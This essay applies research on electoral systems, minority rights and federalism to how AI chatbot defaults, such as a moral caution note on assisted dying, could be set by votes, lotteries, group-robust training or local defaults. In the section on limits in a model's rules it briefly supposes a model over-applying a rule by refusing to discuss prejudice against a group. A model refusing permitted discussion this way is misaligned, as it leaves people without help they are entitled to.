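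There may also have been less change to explain. Powell had argued in 2009 that the studies finding no difference relied on an unusual decade. Golder and Lloyd reexamined the same data in *Re-evaluating the relationship between electoral rules and ideological congruence* (2013) and found that proportional systems produced better and more consistent representation in parliament, but no advantage in government. A 2016 study by Ferland, covering most of the postwar period, also found no difference between governments under the two systems, either at the start or at the end of their terms.

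The evidence that proportional systems produce parliaments closer to the median is thus fairly strong, since both sides found it. The evidence does not establish whether proportional or majoritarian governments are closer. Researchers have only a handful of long-standing majoritarian democracies to study, so they could easily miss a modest difference in either direction.

Majoritarian governments seem quicker to respond when public opinion changes. Most of the studies in Golder and Ferland's review find this, and they offer two plausible reasons. A single governing party knows voters can blame it for inaction, and it doesn't need a partner's consent to change course. One comparison found the opposite, with Denmark's governments more responsive than Britain's.

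### Whether losers accept the result

An electoral system should be judged by whether losers accept the result and winners hold the next election fairly, as well as by closeness to the median. Bormann and Golder argue that both are more likely when little is at stake. Losers will wait for the next election if they have a reasonable chance of winning it, would lose a lot by fighting, and find life under their opponents bearable.

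In theory, both majoritarian and proportional rules can keep the stakes of an election low. Majoritarian competition draws the parties together, so losing matters less, but if the parties polarise anyway, the winner takes all the power and losing becomes frightening. Proportional rules let parties spread out but make them share power. Bormann and Golder therefore expected no simple ranking of the two systems, and found none.

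They first compared expert ratings of 199 legislative elections held between 2012 and 2021 on aspects such as voter registration, media coverage and vote counting. Proportional elections scored slightly higher on all eleven aspects, but the differences were small compared with the variation within each type of system. Some of the gap may also come from the rating method, because an election scores lower if it penalises small parties, as every majoritarian election does.

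Their second source recorded problems in elections since 1945, such as harassment of the opposition or a ban on its leaders. They analysed four kinds of problem in three ways each. Only one of the twelve estimates was statistically significant. It favoured proportional rules, but was no longer significant once they controlled for national wealth and the year, or for the region of the world. Countries with proportional elections tend to be richer and often have older democracies, so a simple comparison makes proportional rules look better than they are. Even without a consistent difference between the averages, the choice of rule could make a large difference in particular countries.

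### What carries over to a default

A default resembles a government's policy more than a parliament's seats. Everyone who asks the woman's question about assisted dying gets the same default answer, just as everyone in a country lives under the same law. For a single default, the evidence about governments is therefore more relevant than the evidence about parliaments, and neither family of rules clearly does better on that evidence. A lottery over answers is more like a parliament because it can match the spread of opinion across many conversations, although each user still gets only one answer.

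Golder and Ferland note that very few studies check whether governments' policies match what citizens want. One that did, by Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips in 2012, found that American states turned majority opinion into policy only about half the time. Most of the research also places people on a single left–right scale, and parties tend to match their voters less well on social and cultural questions than on economic ones. Assisted dying and many other contested defaults are social questions, so a close match on the left–right scale would be weak evidence of a close match on them.

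A common practice in AI training resembles winner-take-all districts, though the parallel is not exact. The developer keeps only the majority's choice on each pair of answers, so one side wins each pair outright. Suppose 55% of evaluators favour a moral note on every question. The answer with the note wins about 57% of pairs if three randomly chosen evaluators judge each pair, and about 84% if 101 do. Adding evaluators makes each label a better guide to the majority's view but leaves the minority with fewer labels. A developer who adds evaluators to represent the public better could therefore represent the 45% less well.

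Setting AI defaults involves no coalition bargaining unless somebody builds it into the process. Governments need coalitions because they have to stay in office for years and decide thousands of questions together, but a panel can vote on one default at a time without them. If the hundred people elected a proportional panel and it voted head to head on the three answers, B would win without any party having to form a government. The panel would keep the representative membership of a proportional system and avoid the drift towards one side that coalitions can cause. But its members couldn't trade votes across questions, so they couldn't give up a default they care little about for one that matters to them.

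Defaults also lack a scheduled next election. Bormann and Golder defend majoritarian democracy on the grounds that the sides share power over time, because today's losers may win in four or five years. OpenAI replaced its 2025 rulebook in October 2026, but no public vote prompted the change, and supporters of the losing answer on assisted dying have no scheduled chance to reverse it. A company could promise to reopen contested defaults at fixed intervals, such as every two years. Ferland's study gives another reason to do so. Congruence between governments and the median voter declined during governments' terms under both kinds of rule, because the government moved away in majoritarian countries and the median voter did in proportional ones. A default could likewise drift from public opinion because the company edits it or because opinion changes and nobody measures the change.

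An opposition would be harder to build. In a parliament, the losing parties have seats, staff and a strong motive to point out what the government gets wrong. People whose ratings were outvoted in AI training usually don't know it, and the 35 supporters of strong discouragement have no spokesperson to explain their case to the other 65. A company can at least give critics a starting point by publishing how people voted and which answer came second.

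In other respects, losing a vote on a default is easier to bear than losing an election. A user who knows about the default can often change it or try another chatbot, while a citizen can't choose to live under the losing party's tax law. By Bormann and Golder's reasoning, this should make the losing side more willing to accept the result and give campaigners less reason to rig a consultation.

Elections are also a roundabout way to find the median on a question that people can answer directly. Voters elect politicians because nobody can consult the whole public about every decision, and the gap between citizens' views and policy can grow at each step from votes to seats to governments to laws. A developer who wants the median default on moral caution can ask a sample of people how much caution they want and take the middle answer. Elected or randomly chosen panels make more sense for drafting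 the options or answering questions that nobody foresaw.

Powell's findings on polarisation seem most useful at the drafting stage. Political parties sometimes move towards the voters, but drafts A, B and C stay where the company's staff put them. If all the drafts are near the median, even a plurality vote can't do much harm. If the staff had drafted only A and C, a majority vote would choose A, a full step from the median, by 55 to 45. Any other rule that gives the whole result to the more popular draft would also choose A.

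## How minorities can be protected

Losing a vote matters less if today's losers can win the next one. A persistent minority cannot expect that, because the same majority forms each time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy gives the example of indigenous peoples in developed societies.

Suppose the same 30 out of 100 people disagree with the other 70 on each of 100 yes-or-no questions about a chatbot's defaults. Under majority rule, the 30 win none of them. Under the lottery rule, with a new draw for each question, they win about 30, and usually between 21 and 39. Now suppose the vote still splits 70 to 30, but a different random group of 30 is in the minority each time. Under majority rule, everyone then wins about 70 questions, which looks fair. The vote totals are identical in the two cases, so a company has to record how each person voted across many questions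 to tell whether it has a persistent minority.

### Voice, occasional wins and safety

A group can have a voice in a decision, get its way some of the time, or be safe from serious harm, and none of these guarantees the others. Suppose the 30 are disabled people who fear that a chatbot will treat disability as a reason for wanting to die. Seats on a panel would give them a voice, but the other members could outvote them. A lottery would let them win about 30 questions, but they would have a 70% chance of losing the one that frightens them. If five questions were that serious, their chance of winning all five would be about 1 in 400. A fixed rule against presenting disability as a reason to die would protect them from that harm even if they had no seats and lost every vote.

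Minorities that are kept safe could still lose on every other question. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry distinguishes this problem from majority tyranny, since a majority may sincerely try to treat a minority well but never agree with it about what good treatment is. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that such a society publicly treats the minority as inferior, which weakens the society's claim to the minority's obedience. *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021) argues that equal votes don't give people equal power in this situation, because members of the majority also have power from their numbers. Real equality may then require formally unequal procedures, such as federalism.

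### Rights that no vote can remove

Levitsky and Ziblatt (2025) argue in *When Should the Majority Rule?* that democracies must protect both individual liberty (including free speech, freedom of conscience and equality before the law) and the democratic process itself from majorities. Juan Perón won Argentina's 1946 election fairly, but his majority in Congress then impeached three of the five Supreme Court judges and made it a crime to disrespect the government. In a vote on AI defaults, the equivalent would be a majority voting to stop counting some group's ballots.

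Making a subject a right leaves less for people to decide. Levitsky and Ziblatt want majorities to decide elections and ordinary laws, and they criticise the US Supreme Court for striking down laws on child labour, wages and working hours in the early twentieth century. They also accept that people will always dispute which liberties need protection.

Some evidence suggests that rights and courts work better than other safeguards. *Powersharing and Democratic Survival* (Graham, Miller and Strøm, 2016) compared political institutions in 180 countries between 1975 and 2010. Constraints on leaders, such as independent courts and protection for religious practice, helped democracies survive whether or not the country had recently had a civil conflict. Guaranteed seats or offices for particular groups helped only after a conflict, and dividing power between regions made democracies less stable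 in countries that had recently had one.

But a democracy can survive while treating a minority badly. The measure of constraints also includes bans on ethnic parties, which might silence a minority instead of protecting it. And it mostly records the written law, not how officials apply it.

### Supermajorities and vetoes

Requiring more than a simple majority lets a minority block change, which protects any group that prefers things as they are, whether or not it is vulnerable. Levitsky and Ziblatt note that limits on majorities have often benefited powerful groups, including slaveholders in the American South and, later, defenders of racial segregation. Bormann and Golder add that a minority seeking change may do better under simple majority rule. For example, users whose religion a chatbot handles clumsily need a new default, and a two-thirds rule would make that change harder to win.

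A higher threshold can even harm the smallest group. Suppose three groups of 40, 35 and 25 people vote as blocs. Under simple majority rule, any two of them can win together, so the group of 25 is as useful an ally as the other two. If a proposal needs 70 votes, it passes exactly when the groups of 40 and 35 both support it, so the group of 25 can no longer help to pass a proposal or block one.

### Cumulative voting

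In *Tests of Political Fairness*, the civil rights lawyer Lani Guinier proposed cumulative voting for American councils where voting splits along racial lines. A city electing five councillors gives every voter five votes, and voters may put all five on one candidate, so they can form their own groups according to what they care about. The usual remedy was to draw some districts in which a minority group formed the majority. Guinier objected that this leaves the government to assign people to groups and does nothing for a minority scattered across a city.

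If 100 voters have five votes each to fill five seats, and 17 of them give all their votes to the same candidate, that candidate gets 85. The other 83 voters have 415 votes, which is only 83 each for five candidates, so they can't fill every seat. In general, a group that votes this way is sure of a seat if it makes up more than 1/(n + 1) of the voters, where n is the number of seats.

The group has to coordinate, though. A bloc of 30 voters has 150 votes. If it spreads them evenly over three candidates, each gets 50, and the other 70 voters can fill all five seats by giving five candidates 70 votes each. *Minority Representation under Cumulative and Limited Voting* (Brockington, Donovan and colleagues, 1998) cites surveys in one city where 36% of Latino voters gave at least one vote to a non-Latino candidate. Those voters may have wanted to do so, but it makes a Latino seat less certain.

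Brockington and colleagues examined American councils and school boards that had adopted cumulative voting or a similar system in which each voter has fewer votes than there are seats. Black candidates won seats at about the same rate as in larger places with single-seat districts, and at a higher rate than in some small southern places with such districts. The results for Latino candidates were less clear. Cumulative voting thus did roughly as well as drawing districts by race, and it does not require drawing districts.

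A developer could use cumulative voting on questions instead of candidates. Suppose a hundred people each have five votes to spread over five defaults. If the majority of 70 puts one vote each on every default, the minority of 30 can put 75 votes on each of the two it cares about most and win both by 75 to 70. The majority could defend those two by moving votes there, but it would have fewer left for the other three. Guinier wanted minorities to have this sort of influence at every stage of government and called the aim "taking turns". Like any scheme that gives people a fixed number of votes, cumulative voting lets a minority win what matters most to it but doesn't guarantee that it will, because the majority can concentrate its votes too.

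### Sharing power or rewarding broad appeal

The political scientist Arend Lijphart proposed that groups in deeply divided countries should share power by design. His original scheme, consociational democracy, combines a grand coalition of the main groups, a veto and some self-government for each, and proportional representation. In *Constitutional Design for Divided Societies* (2004), he recommended proportional elections from party lists and rules that prescribe how the groups share power in the cabinet.

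Lijphart's main rival, Donald Horowitz, would rather give politicians a reason to seek votes outside their own group. One way is the alternative vote, in which voters rank the candidates and the last-placed candidates drop out one by one until somebody has a majority. Suppose two candidates from the majority group have 36 and 34 first choices, and a minority candidate has 30. The minority candidate drops out and those 30 voters' second choices decide the winner, so both majority candidates have a reason to seek those voters' support in advance. Another way is Nigeria's rule that a candidate needs substantial support in at least two-thirds of the states to win the presidency.

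The alternative vote does not help the 30 if the other 70 unite behind one candidate, who then wins on the first count. It also fails where each group lives in its own region, because candidates there have no voters from other groups to win over. Bormann and Golder note that only Australia, Fiji and Papua New Guinea have held elections under this system, so there is little evidence. *Cross-Ethnic Voting*, which also considers other rules with the same aim, argues that voting across ethnic lines is more common than critics believe.

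Neither approach has a good record of adoption. In *Ethnic Power Sharing*, Horowitz (2014) counted 78 countries with serious ethnic conflict between 1980 and 2010, of which only about 20 adopted even one power-sharing device or practice in central government. Nine of these arrangements lasted, and Horowitz counted between four and six that achieved a reasonable degree of sustained power-sharing. Countries tend to try such arrangements when things are already going badly, so the failures don't show that the arrangements caused the trouble.

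Horowitz argues that majorities want majority rule, so they accept guarantees for minorities only when the majority is weak and try to escape those guarantees when it recovers. Greek Cypriots overthrew such an arrangement in 1963. Where the guarantees hold, vetoes can deadlock the government on the questions that the groups made the agreement to settle.

Horowitz's preferred approach can also decay. Before Malaysia's independence, the leading Malay party faced a Malay rival and needed Chinese votes, so the two communities' parties formed a coalition and compromised. Over the following decades, Malay politicians influenced the drawing of electoral districts so that Chinese votes elected fewer members. Chinese and Indian citizens could still vote, but they lost influence over many national decisions.

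### Whether proportional elections reduce conflict

Lijphart's supporters expect proportional elections to reduce violence by giving every group a stake in the system. Several studies do find less violence in countries with proportional rules. But Bormann and Golder point out that these studies never tested whether the rules weaken the link between social diversity and violence, as the theory predicts. *The Myth of Consociationalism?* tested this across 101 countries and found that proportional rules, if anything, made violence in diverse societies worse.

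The opposite fear, that proportional elections harden ethnic divisions, also has weak support. *Measuring Ethnic Voting* compared 43 countries and found less voting along ethnic lines under proportional rules. The effect may also depend on a country's other institutions. 50 Shades of Federalism's *Why we should stop cherry-picking in the analysis of consociational institutions* reports on 556 regional cases in 21 post-war countries that were neither full democracies nor full dictatorships. In those cases, the complete set of Lijphart's institutions was associated with a lower risk of violence. The evidence doesn't show that proportional elections generally calm or inflame ethnic conflict.

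Bormann and Golder report that power-sharing coalitions between ethnic groups are less common in countries with proportional elections than in those with majoritarian ones, which is especially hard to reconcile with Lijphart's theory. Geography may partly explain why electoral rules matter less than one might expect. In much of sub-Saharan Africa, ethnic groups live in separate areas and elect their own members from single-seat districts, so parliaments are often as proportional as they would be under party lists.

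Even a fully proportional parliament can leave a minority powerless, because governments carry out policy and parties outside them mostly can't. A group's influence depends on whether others need its votes, which a proportional share of seats doesn't ensure. If one party has 70 seats and another has 30, the larger party never needs the smaller one. If three parties have 48, 47 and 5 seats, any two can form a majority, so the party with 5 has as strong a bargaining position as the others.

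### Limits in a model's rules

The closest thing AI has to a constitutional right is a limit that neither a vote nor a business customer can remove. Anthropic's hard constraints mostly guard against catastrophes such as bioweapons attacks, so they wouldn't prevent a default that insults a small religious group. But its January 2026 constitution also includes protections that are closer to minority rights. Under these, Claude should refuse to help a business discriminate illegally against users and should ignore instructions to demean them.

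A written limit works only as far as training makes the model follow it, and no court can strike down an answer before a user reads it. A model can also apply a limit too broadly. For example, a model with a rule against demeaning a group may refuse to discuss the prejudice that members of that group face. Testing the model on questions from the people a limit is meant to protect would reveal both where it breaks the limit and where it applies the limit too broadly.

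### Training for the worst-served group

Earlier methods of averaging people's priorities can give a 30% minority much less than 30% of the disputes. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proposed a remedy in *MaxMin-RLHF*. Their method sorts evaluators into groups by their choices, without needing to know who they are, and trains a reward model for each group. It then trains the chatbot to make the lowest group's average reward as high as possible. In symbols, it maximises

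min(R₁, R₂, …, R_K)

where R₁ is the average reward that the first of K groups gets from the chatbot's answers, R₂ is the second group's, and so on.

In tests on small, now long-outdated models, the method raised minority groups' win rates by over 33% compared with standard training, and the majority did no worse. The groups were artificial and wanted things that one answer could often combine, such as a positive tone and brevity. It is harder to serve people who want opposite defaults on assisted dying. The later *Group Robust Preference Optimization* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) drops the separate reward models and gives extra weight during training to whichever groups the chatbot is serving worst.

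If a person's loss is again the distance from their favourite answer, this approach chooses B, the brief note on assisted dying, because nobody is more than one step away from it. It would also choose B if 97 people wanted A (no moral caution) and 3 wanted C (strong discouragement), so three people could move everyone's default from A to B. A proportional lottery would give those three their preferred answer in only 3% of conversations.

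The approach therefore protects small groups very strongly, whatever they want. It also requires a way to compare satisfaction between groups. A group that rates everything low looks badly served and moves the chatbot towards its views, so people have a reason to exaggerate their dissatisfaction.

### Agreement across opposed groups

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, applies an idea similar to Horowitz's. Users write notes correcting misleading posts and rate one another's notes. The software publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Birdwatch*, named after an early version of the system. The software predicts each rating as

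overall average + rater's generosity + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The software estimates all of these from the ratings, without anyone labelling users as left-wing or right-wing. When a note has a strong slant, one side rates it high and the other rates it low. The software attributes that pattern to slant and gives the note little credit for quality.

In a simplified version, suppose 70 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 30 have a viewpoint of −1. If 95% of the larger camp and 25% of the smaller one find a note helpful, 74 people find it helpful in total. If 65% of each camp find another note helpful, the total is only 65. But the second note gets the higher quality score, because the midpoint between the two camps' percentages is 65% for the second note and 60% for the first. Like the group-aware consensus in Anthropic's public consultation, this scoring removes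 the larger camp's advantage in numbers. It also gives writers who want their notes published a reason to phrase them so that the other side can accept them.

Published notes seem to be accurate and to reduce reposting. Allen, Desai and colleagues (2024) found that about 97% of a sample of notes about Covid vaccines were accurate. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a published note cut later reposts by about 46%. Over a post's whole life, the reduction was only about 12%, because most reposting happens before the note appears.

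The drawback is that most notes never appear. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research organisation, found in 2025 that over 90% of submitted notes had never been published. Some of those were surely poor, but others were accurate notes on subjects where the two sides couldn't agree. X can leave a post without a note, but a chatbot has to give some answer, so a developer who required agreement across camps would need a fallback for the most divisive questions.

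Like group-aware consensus, the method can overlook a small minority. Its single scale of viewpoints captures the main political divide, and people who differ from both sides have little effect on the estimates.

### Giving prejudice its share

Graber (1996), responding to Guinier's proposals, observed that the *Federalist Papers*, the essays that defended the US constitution, favour institutions meant to reduce the influence of every prejudice rather than represent all prejudices equally. The same objection applies to each of these ways of combining preferences, since they help people who hold a prejudice as readily as people who suffer from it.

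*A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) raised the problem for AI when it criticised Delphi, a model that learned to make moral judgements from the answers of online workers. The paper points out that majorities in some parts of Europe hold hostile views of Roma people, and that a model trained on crowd opinion could inherit them. It did not measure this in Delphi, but the arithmetic supports the argument. Suppose a group makes up 2% of the population and the rest disagree about whether a chatbot should warn users against the group's members. The table shows how often the warning would appear.

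| Rule | 20% want the warning | 60% want the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | Never | Always |
| Lottery rule | 20% of answers | 60% of answers |
| Best result for the worst-served side | 50% of answers | 50% of answers |

The last row assumes that the two sides want opposite things equally strongly. With 20% support for the prejudice, majority rule protects the group completely, while both alternatives let the prejudice influence the result. With 60% support, majority rule is the worst of the three, but no rule in the table prevents the harm. Proportional influence hardly helps the targets because their own share is only 2%. Requiring agreement across camps blocks the warning if one camp rejects it. But if the left and the right share the prejudice, the software would count this as broad agreement and rate the warning highly.

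A supporter of proportional rules could reply that people should discuss the question before voting because some would change their minds. Talat and colleagues also value debate, and they note that public opinion on slavery and homosexuality changed through disagreement. But the chatbot would insult people until opinion changed, so protecting them requires a limit that applies regardless of the vote.

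### Who sets the limits

If a company alone writes the limits that protect minorities from majority-chosen defaults, it is again deciding contested values for everyone. If a majority writes them, minorities depend on its goodwill. Giving every minority a veto over the limits would let prejudiced minorities block them.

Some limits that protect minorities follow from the reasons for voting itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry calls these internal limits. If people should have equal votes because they are equals, a vote that treats some of them as inferiors undermines its own authority. Anyone who defends majority rule, or a lottery, on grounds of equal respect therefore has a reason to exclude the warning in the table. This argument doesn't require a neutral authority to supply the values, though people will still disagree about how to apply them.

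Both sides of the assisted dying debate could try to turn their preferred default into a right. Supporters of C might say that anything less than strong discouragement endangers vulnerable people, and supporters of A might say that moralising insults the dying. If the company accepted both claims, no answer would be left. Under Levitsky and Ziblatt's distinction, it would protect people's basic standing and leave ordinary policy to the vote. For example, it could forbid the chatbot to suggest that a disabled person's life is worth less than another's, and still let people vote on A, B and C.

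Malaysia's experience suggests that a limit also needs to be protected by someone the majority doesn't control. A company can edit its own rules, as OpenAI did when it let users override a principle that had been fixed. It could commit to publishing its reasons for weakening any limit and consulting the people affected before the change takes effect. An outside body that could delay the change would protect minorities better, though its own power would need limits too.

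Timing may matter as much as who is in charge. In 1978, as Nigeria prepared to leave military rule after a civil war, every group feared renewed conflict and none knew who would be the next victim. Horowitz thinks this uncertainty made it possible to require presidents to have support across the country. A company could imitate those conditions by having people agree on the limits before it shows them any defaults or tells them which views are in the majority, because people who already know they are in the majority have much less reason to protect the minority.

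## One default or several across many countries

A view that loses a worldwide vote may have majority support in some countries, so a company could spare many people from being outvoted by setting local defaults, which each apply only in one country or community. The more people disagree with others in their own country, the less this helps, because a national default can't settle those disagreements. Some defaults have to be the same everywhere, and for those somebody has to decide how much weight to give people in large and small countries.

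### Three countries and two defaults

Suppose the hundred people live in three countries and choose between two defaults for questions about assisted dying. The permissive default gives no moral caution, and the restrictive one adds the brief note.

| Country | People | Want permissive | Want restrictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 60 | 33 (55%) | 27 |
| Medium | 25 | 5 (20%) | 20 |
| Small | 15 | 3 (20%) | 12 |
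| Total | 100 | 41 | 59 |

A single restrictive default gives 59 people what they want. If each country gets the default its own majority prefers, the number rises to 65, with 33 people in the large country, 20 in the medium one and 12 in the small one.

The economist Wallace Oates made the general argument in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972), a book about which level of government should provide which services. If a service costs no more to provide locally than centrally, and one area's choice doesn't affect people elsewhere, then giving each area the level that suits its residents best is at least as good as any uniform level, because areas that like the uniform level can still have it and the others can do better.

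Switching from the restrictive worldwide default to local ones changes nothing in the two smaller countries. In the large country, 33 people gain and 27 lose, which gives the net gain of six, and those 27 have good reason to prefer the worldwide vote. Local defaults help only if the majority view differs between countries. If support for the permissive default in the large country were 45%, every country would choose the restrictive one, and local votes would add nothing, even though people in the large country would still be more than twice as likely as the others to want the permissive default.

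Oates's condition about costs may be fairly easy to meet. A developer can adjust a shared model for each country with an adaptor, a small set of extra parameters, instead of training a whole model for each one. *PLURAL* (2026), a multi-country dataset meant for this kind of training, has about 18,000 rows each for India and Brazil. Collecting that much data in 150 countries would be expensive, but a large company could afford it. Testing 150 versions of a chatbot every time the shared model changed might be the bigger burden.

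### How much disagreement lies within countries

Statisticians can divide the variation in people's answers into a part between countries and a part within them. In the example, the total variance of the yes-or-no answers is 0.41 × 0.59, or about 0.242. The part between countries is

0.6 × (0.55 − 0.41)² + 0.4 × (0.20 − 0.41)² ≈ 0.029

which is 12% of the total. The other 88% is disagreement between people who live in the same country.

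Real differences between countries are, on average, slightly smaller than that. Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2015), in *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity*, analysed answers to hundreds of questions in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, covering 76 countries. Differences between ethnic groups accounted for only 1–2% of the variation within a country. The share between countries was about five times larger, which implies roughly 5–10%. Psychologists using other measures of values have reached a similar view. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared three sets of surveys and found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most, with conformity the main exception.

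Chatbot defaults are contested on particular subjects, and countries differ more on some of these than on others. *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”* used data on 147,260 people in 88 countries and found that religious values, sexuality and beliefs about out-groups vary a lot between cultures, while economic values and views of science vary less. Views on assisted dying also vary a lot. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) tracked answers to 40 survey questions from 1981 to 2022. The spread between countries' average answers grew by 61% on whether euthanasia is justifiable and by 141% on homosexuality. Most of the growth came in the earlier surveys, and the gaps have since levelled off. Neighbouring countries became more alike over the same period, so one regional default might serve several of them.

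All these surveys ask about people's values rather than what they want from a chatbot. A person can think euthanasia is wrong and still want plain facts about it. There is less evidence about what people want from chatbots. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), one of the best-known collections of opinions on chatbot answers, covers 1,500 English-speaking online workers and has census-representative samples only for Britain and the United States. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), which analyses the same data, notes that the participants include people from only one African country and two South American ones. That is too few countries to show how much of the world's disagreement lies between countries.

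In a larger study, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers to everyday requests. Each request used in the main analysis had one answer leaning towards each end of a scale of values and one balanced answer. One scale ran from traditional to secular values, the other from an emphasis on security to an emphasis on self-expression. In every country, a substantial share of people fell into each of the four combinations of leanings. Most people's average scores were near the balanced point, though averaging a person's choices over several requests would pull the scores towards the middle anyway. These results support a single balanced default, or defaults that individuals can adjust, more than they support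 five national ones.

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models and compared the replies with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries. Depending on the model, country alone explained 7% to 28% of the variation in how closely people agreed with it. That was at least as much as 15 personal characteristics, including education, income and religion, explained together. The gap between Sweden, where people agreed with the models most, and Bulgaria, where they agreed least, was wider than the gap between groups on any single characteristic. Adjusting the data to give every country the same mix of people barely reduced the differences, so the gap wasn't a by-product of Swedes being better educated or less religious.

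These percentages can't be compared directly with the 5–10% from the World Values Survey, because they measure agreement with a model, and two people with opposite views can be equally far from a model's answer. Even so, country and personal characteristics together explained less than half of the variation for every model. For most of the models, country also mattered much less on 21 questions about basic values than on the full set, which included practical controversies. Local defaults therefore seem most useful for a fairly small number of subjects, probably including assisted dying.

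### Communities and individual users

Countries may not be the right unit for setting defaults. *Worldwide evidence of cultural similarity among co-religionists within and across countries* measured the cultural distance between religious groups in 88 countries and found that people who share a denomination and a level of religiosity are culturally similar even across borders. A default for observant Catholics might therefore suit users in both Poland and the Philippines. Ethnic defaults look much less promising, since ethnicity accounts for little of the cultural variation.

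The difficulty is deciding who belongs to which community. Guinier's objection to drawing electoral districts by race applies here because the company would be assigning people to groups. A chatbot that guessed a user's religion from a name or phrasing would often be wrong, and under OpenAI's October 2026 rulebook, models should not adopt a viewpoint merely because the user would probably like it. Community defaults work better if people choose them, for example from a menu of settings written by religious and civic organisations.

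At that point a community default is almost a personal one. If every user could state a preference without effort, all hundred people would get what they wanted without a vote. In the example, 41 people dislike the single restrictive default. If six of them changed the setting, 65 people would have the one they wanted, as many as under local defaults with no changes. A company that makes its settings easy to find may therefore achieve as much as one that runs a vote in every country. But the woman asking about her father still gets whichever default applies to her, because she has probably never opened the settings.

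It may not be obvious which country's default should apply to her. She might live in the small country, hold a passport from the medium one, write in the language of the large one and be asking about her father, who is dying there. A company can detect her location most easily, but the law that matters to her is that of the country where her father lives. I think the legal information should be based on her father's country and the tone should suit her, so even a local default would sometimes have to draw on two countries.

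### How companies localise models now

Defaults already vary between groups of users because models behave differently in different languages. *Clash of Languages* (2026) studied 14 topics and reports that models' political neutral points shift with the language of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues found a similar shift when they gave their everyday requests to 21 models. In English, the answers were almost all secular and favoured self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and security-minded answers. An Indian who writes in Hindi may therefore get a different default from a neighbour who writes in English, although neither companies nor Indian users chose this difference. Language is also a poor substitute for country, since French speakers in Paris and Dakar might want different things.

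Deliberate local defaults are still mostly an idea. When OpenAI published its survey on model behaviour in August 2025, it acknowledged that some cultural divides mean no single default will satisfy everyone. It said the research "points toward future work that could define multiple defaults", each reflecting a different perspective or set of values. But the changes it made at the time were all to one set of defaults for everybody.

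OpenAI's stated policy has since been more cautious. Its *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum and teaching methods. In ChatGPT, localisation may change the language or tone of an answer but not the substance or balance of the facts. Certain limits apply everywhere, including bans on helping with persecution or mass surveillance. This policy follows a rule in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which allowed localisation to override only guidelines, the lowest level of rule, except where the law required more.

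Under that policy, the chatbot's tone could be gentler or brisker depending on the country, but it would stay neutral on the ethics of assisted dying in all three. The brief note is a harder case because it states a fact, that many people have moral objections. Adding it in one country and leaving it out in another arguably changes the balance. OpenAI has a good reason to be strict, since a government that could adjust the balance of facts would have a powerful tool for propaganda. But this strictness means that defaults can't be localised on many of the questions on which countries differ most.

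A company that wanted local defaults would also need suitable drafts for people to vote on. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people prefer a reply that affirms their faith, others a secular one. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. People in a religious country could therefore vote on such a set and still end up with a secular default. Asking the model to write four answers reflecting diverse values raised the figure to 60%.

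### Counting countries when one default must serve all

Sometimes a single default is unavoidable, because local defaults would harm people elsewhere or because the company won't vary the answer. The simplest method is to pool everyone's votes and ignore borders, which gives the restrictive default by 59 to 41. India and China, with over a third of the world's population between them, would dominate a pooled vote if their people all voted alike. People sometimes object to pooling for this reason, but the survey evidence suggests that voters in the two countries would often be on both sides of a question.

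A large country can dominate the others when countries vote as blocs. Suppose each country holds its own vote, then casts one vote for each person in its population, all for the winning side. The large country casts 60 votes for the permissive default and the others cast 40 against it, so it wins with the support of 41 of the 100 people. The 27 people in the large country who opposed it are counted as supporters. Mill criticized the same mistake when he complained about bare majorities of bare majorities.

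Giving each country one vote, as the United Nations General Assembly does, prevents a large country from winning alone. The restrictive default wins by two countries to one. But the method can also let a minority of people overrule the majority. If 13 of the 25 people in the medium country and 8 of the 15 in the small one wanted the permissive default, it would win with 21 supporters out of 100, even if all 60 people in the large country opposed it. In the General Assembly, Tuvalu's vote counts as much as India's, although India has more than 100,000 times as many people.

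#### Square-root weights

In 1946 Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and geneticist, proposed a compromise that aims to give every person the same influence. If *n* people vote independently and each is equally likely to choose either side, the chance that one person's vote decides the result in that country is about

√(2 / (πn))

A voter's chance of being decisive at home is about 10% in the country of 60 people and about 21% in the country of 15. The large country has four times as many people, but each is about half as likely to be decisive. To make up for this, the large country should have twice the small country's power in the final vote. In general, a country's power should be proportional to the square root of its population.

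The square roots here are 7.7, 5 and 3.9. The two smaller countries together have 8.9, so they outvote the large one and the restrictive default wins. With so few countries, though, weights are a poor guide to power. Any two of the three can outvote the third, so each has the same power, just as it would with one vote per country. The weights come closer to producing the voting power Penrose intended when there are dozens of countries and none is very large compared with the rest.

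#### Weights that depend on how united countries are

The assumption that people vote independently is doubtful, since citizens of a country share schools, news and churches. In 2006, the economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson worked out which weights would produce the greatest total benefit without assuming independence. When a country's representative follows the majority at home, the benefit of that country getting its way depends on how many more of its people gain than lose. Each country's weight should therefore be proportional to the margin by which its majority usually outnumbers its minority.

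If people vote independently, that margin grows with the square root of the population, which gives Penrose's weights. If each country instead consists of a few groups whose members think alike, and the groups are larger in larger countries, the margin grows in proportion to population. The best rule therefore depends partly on how people form opinions.

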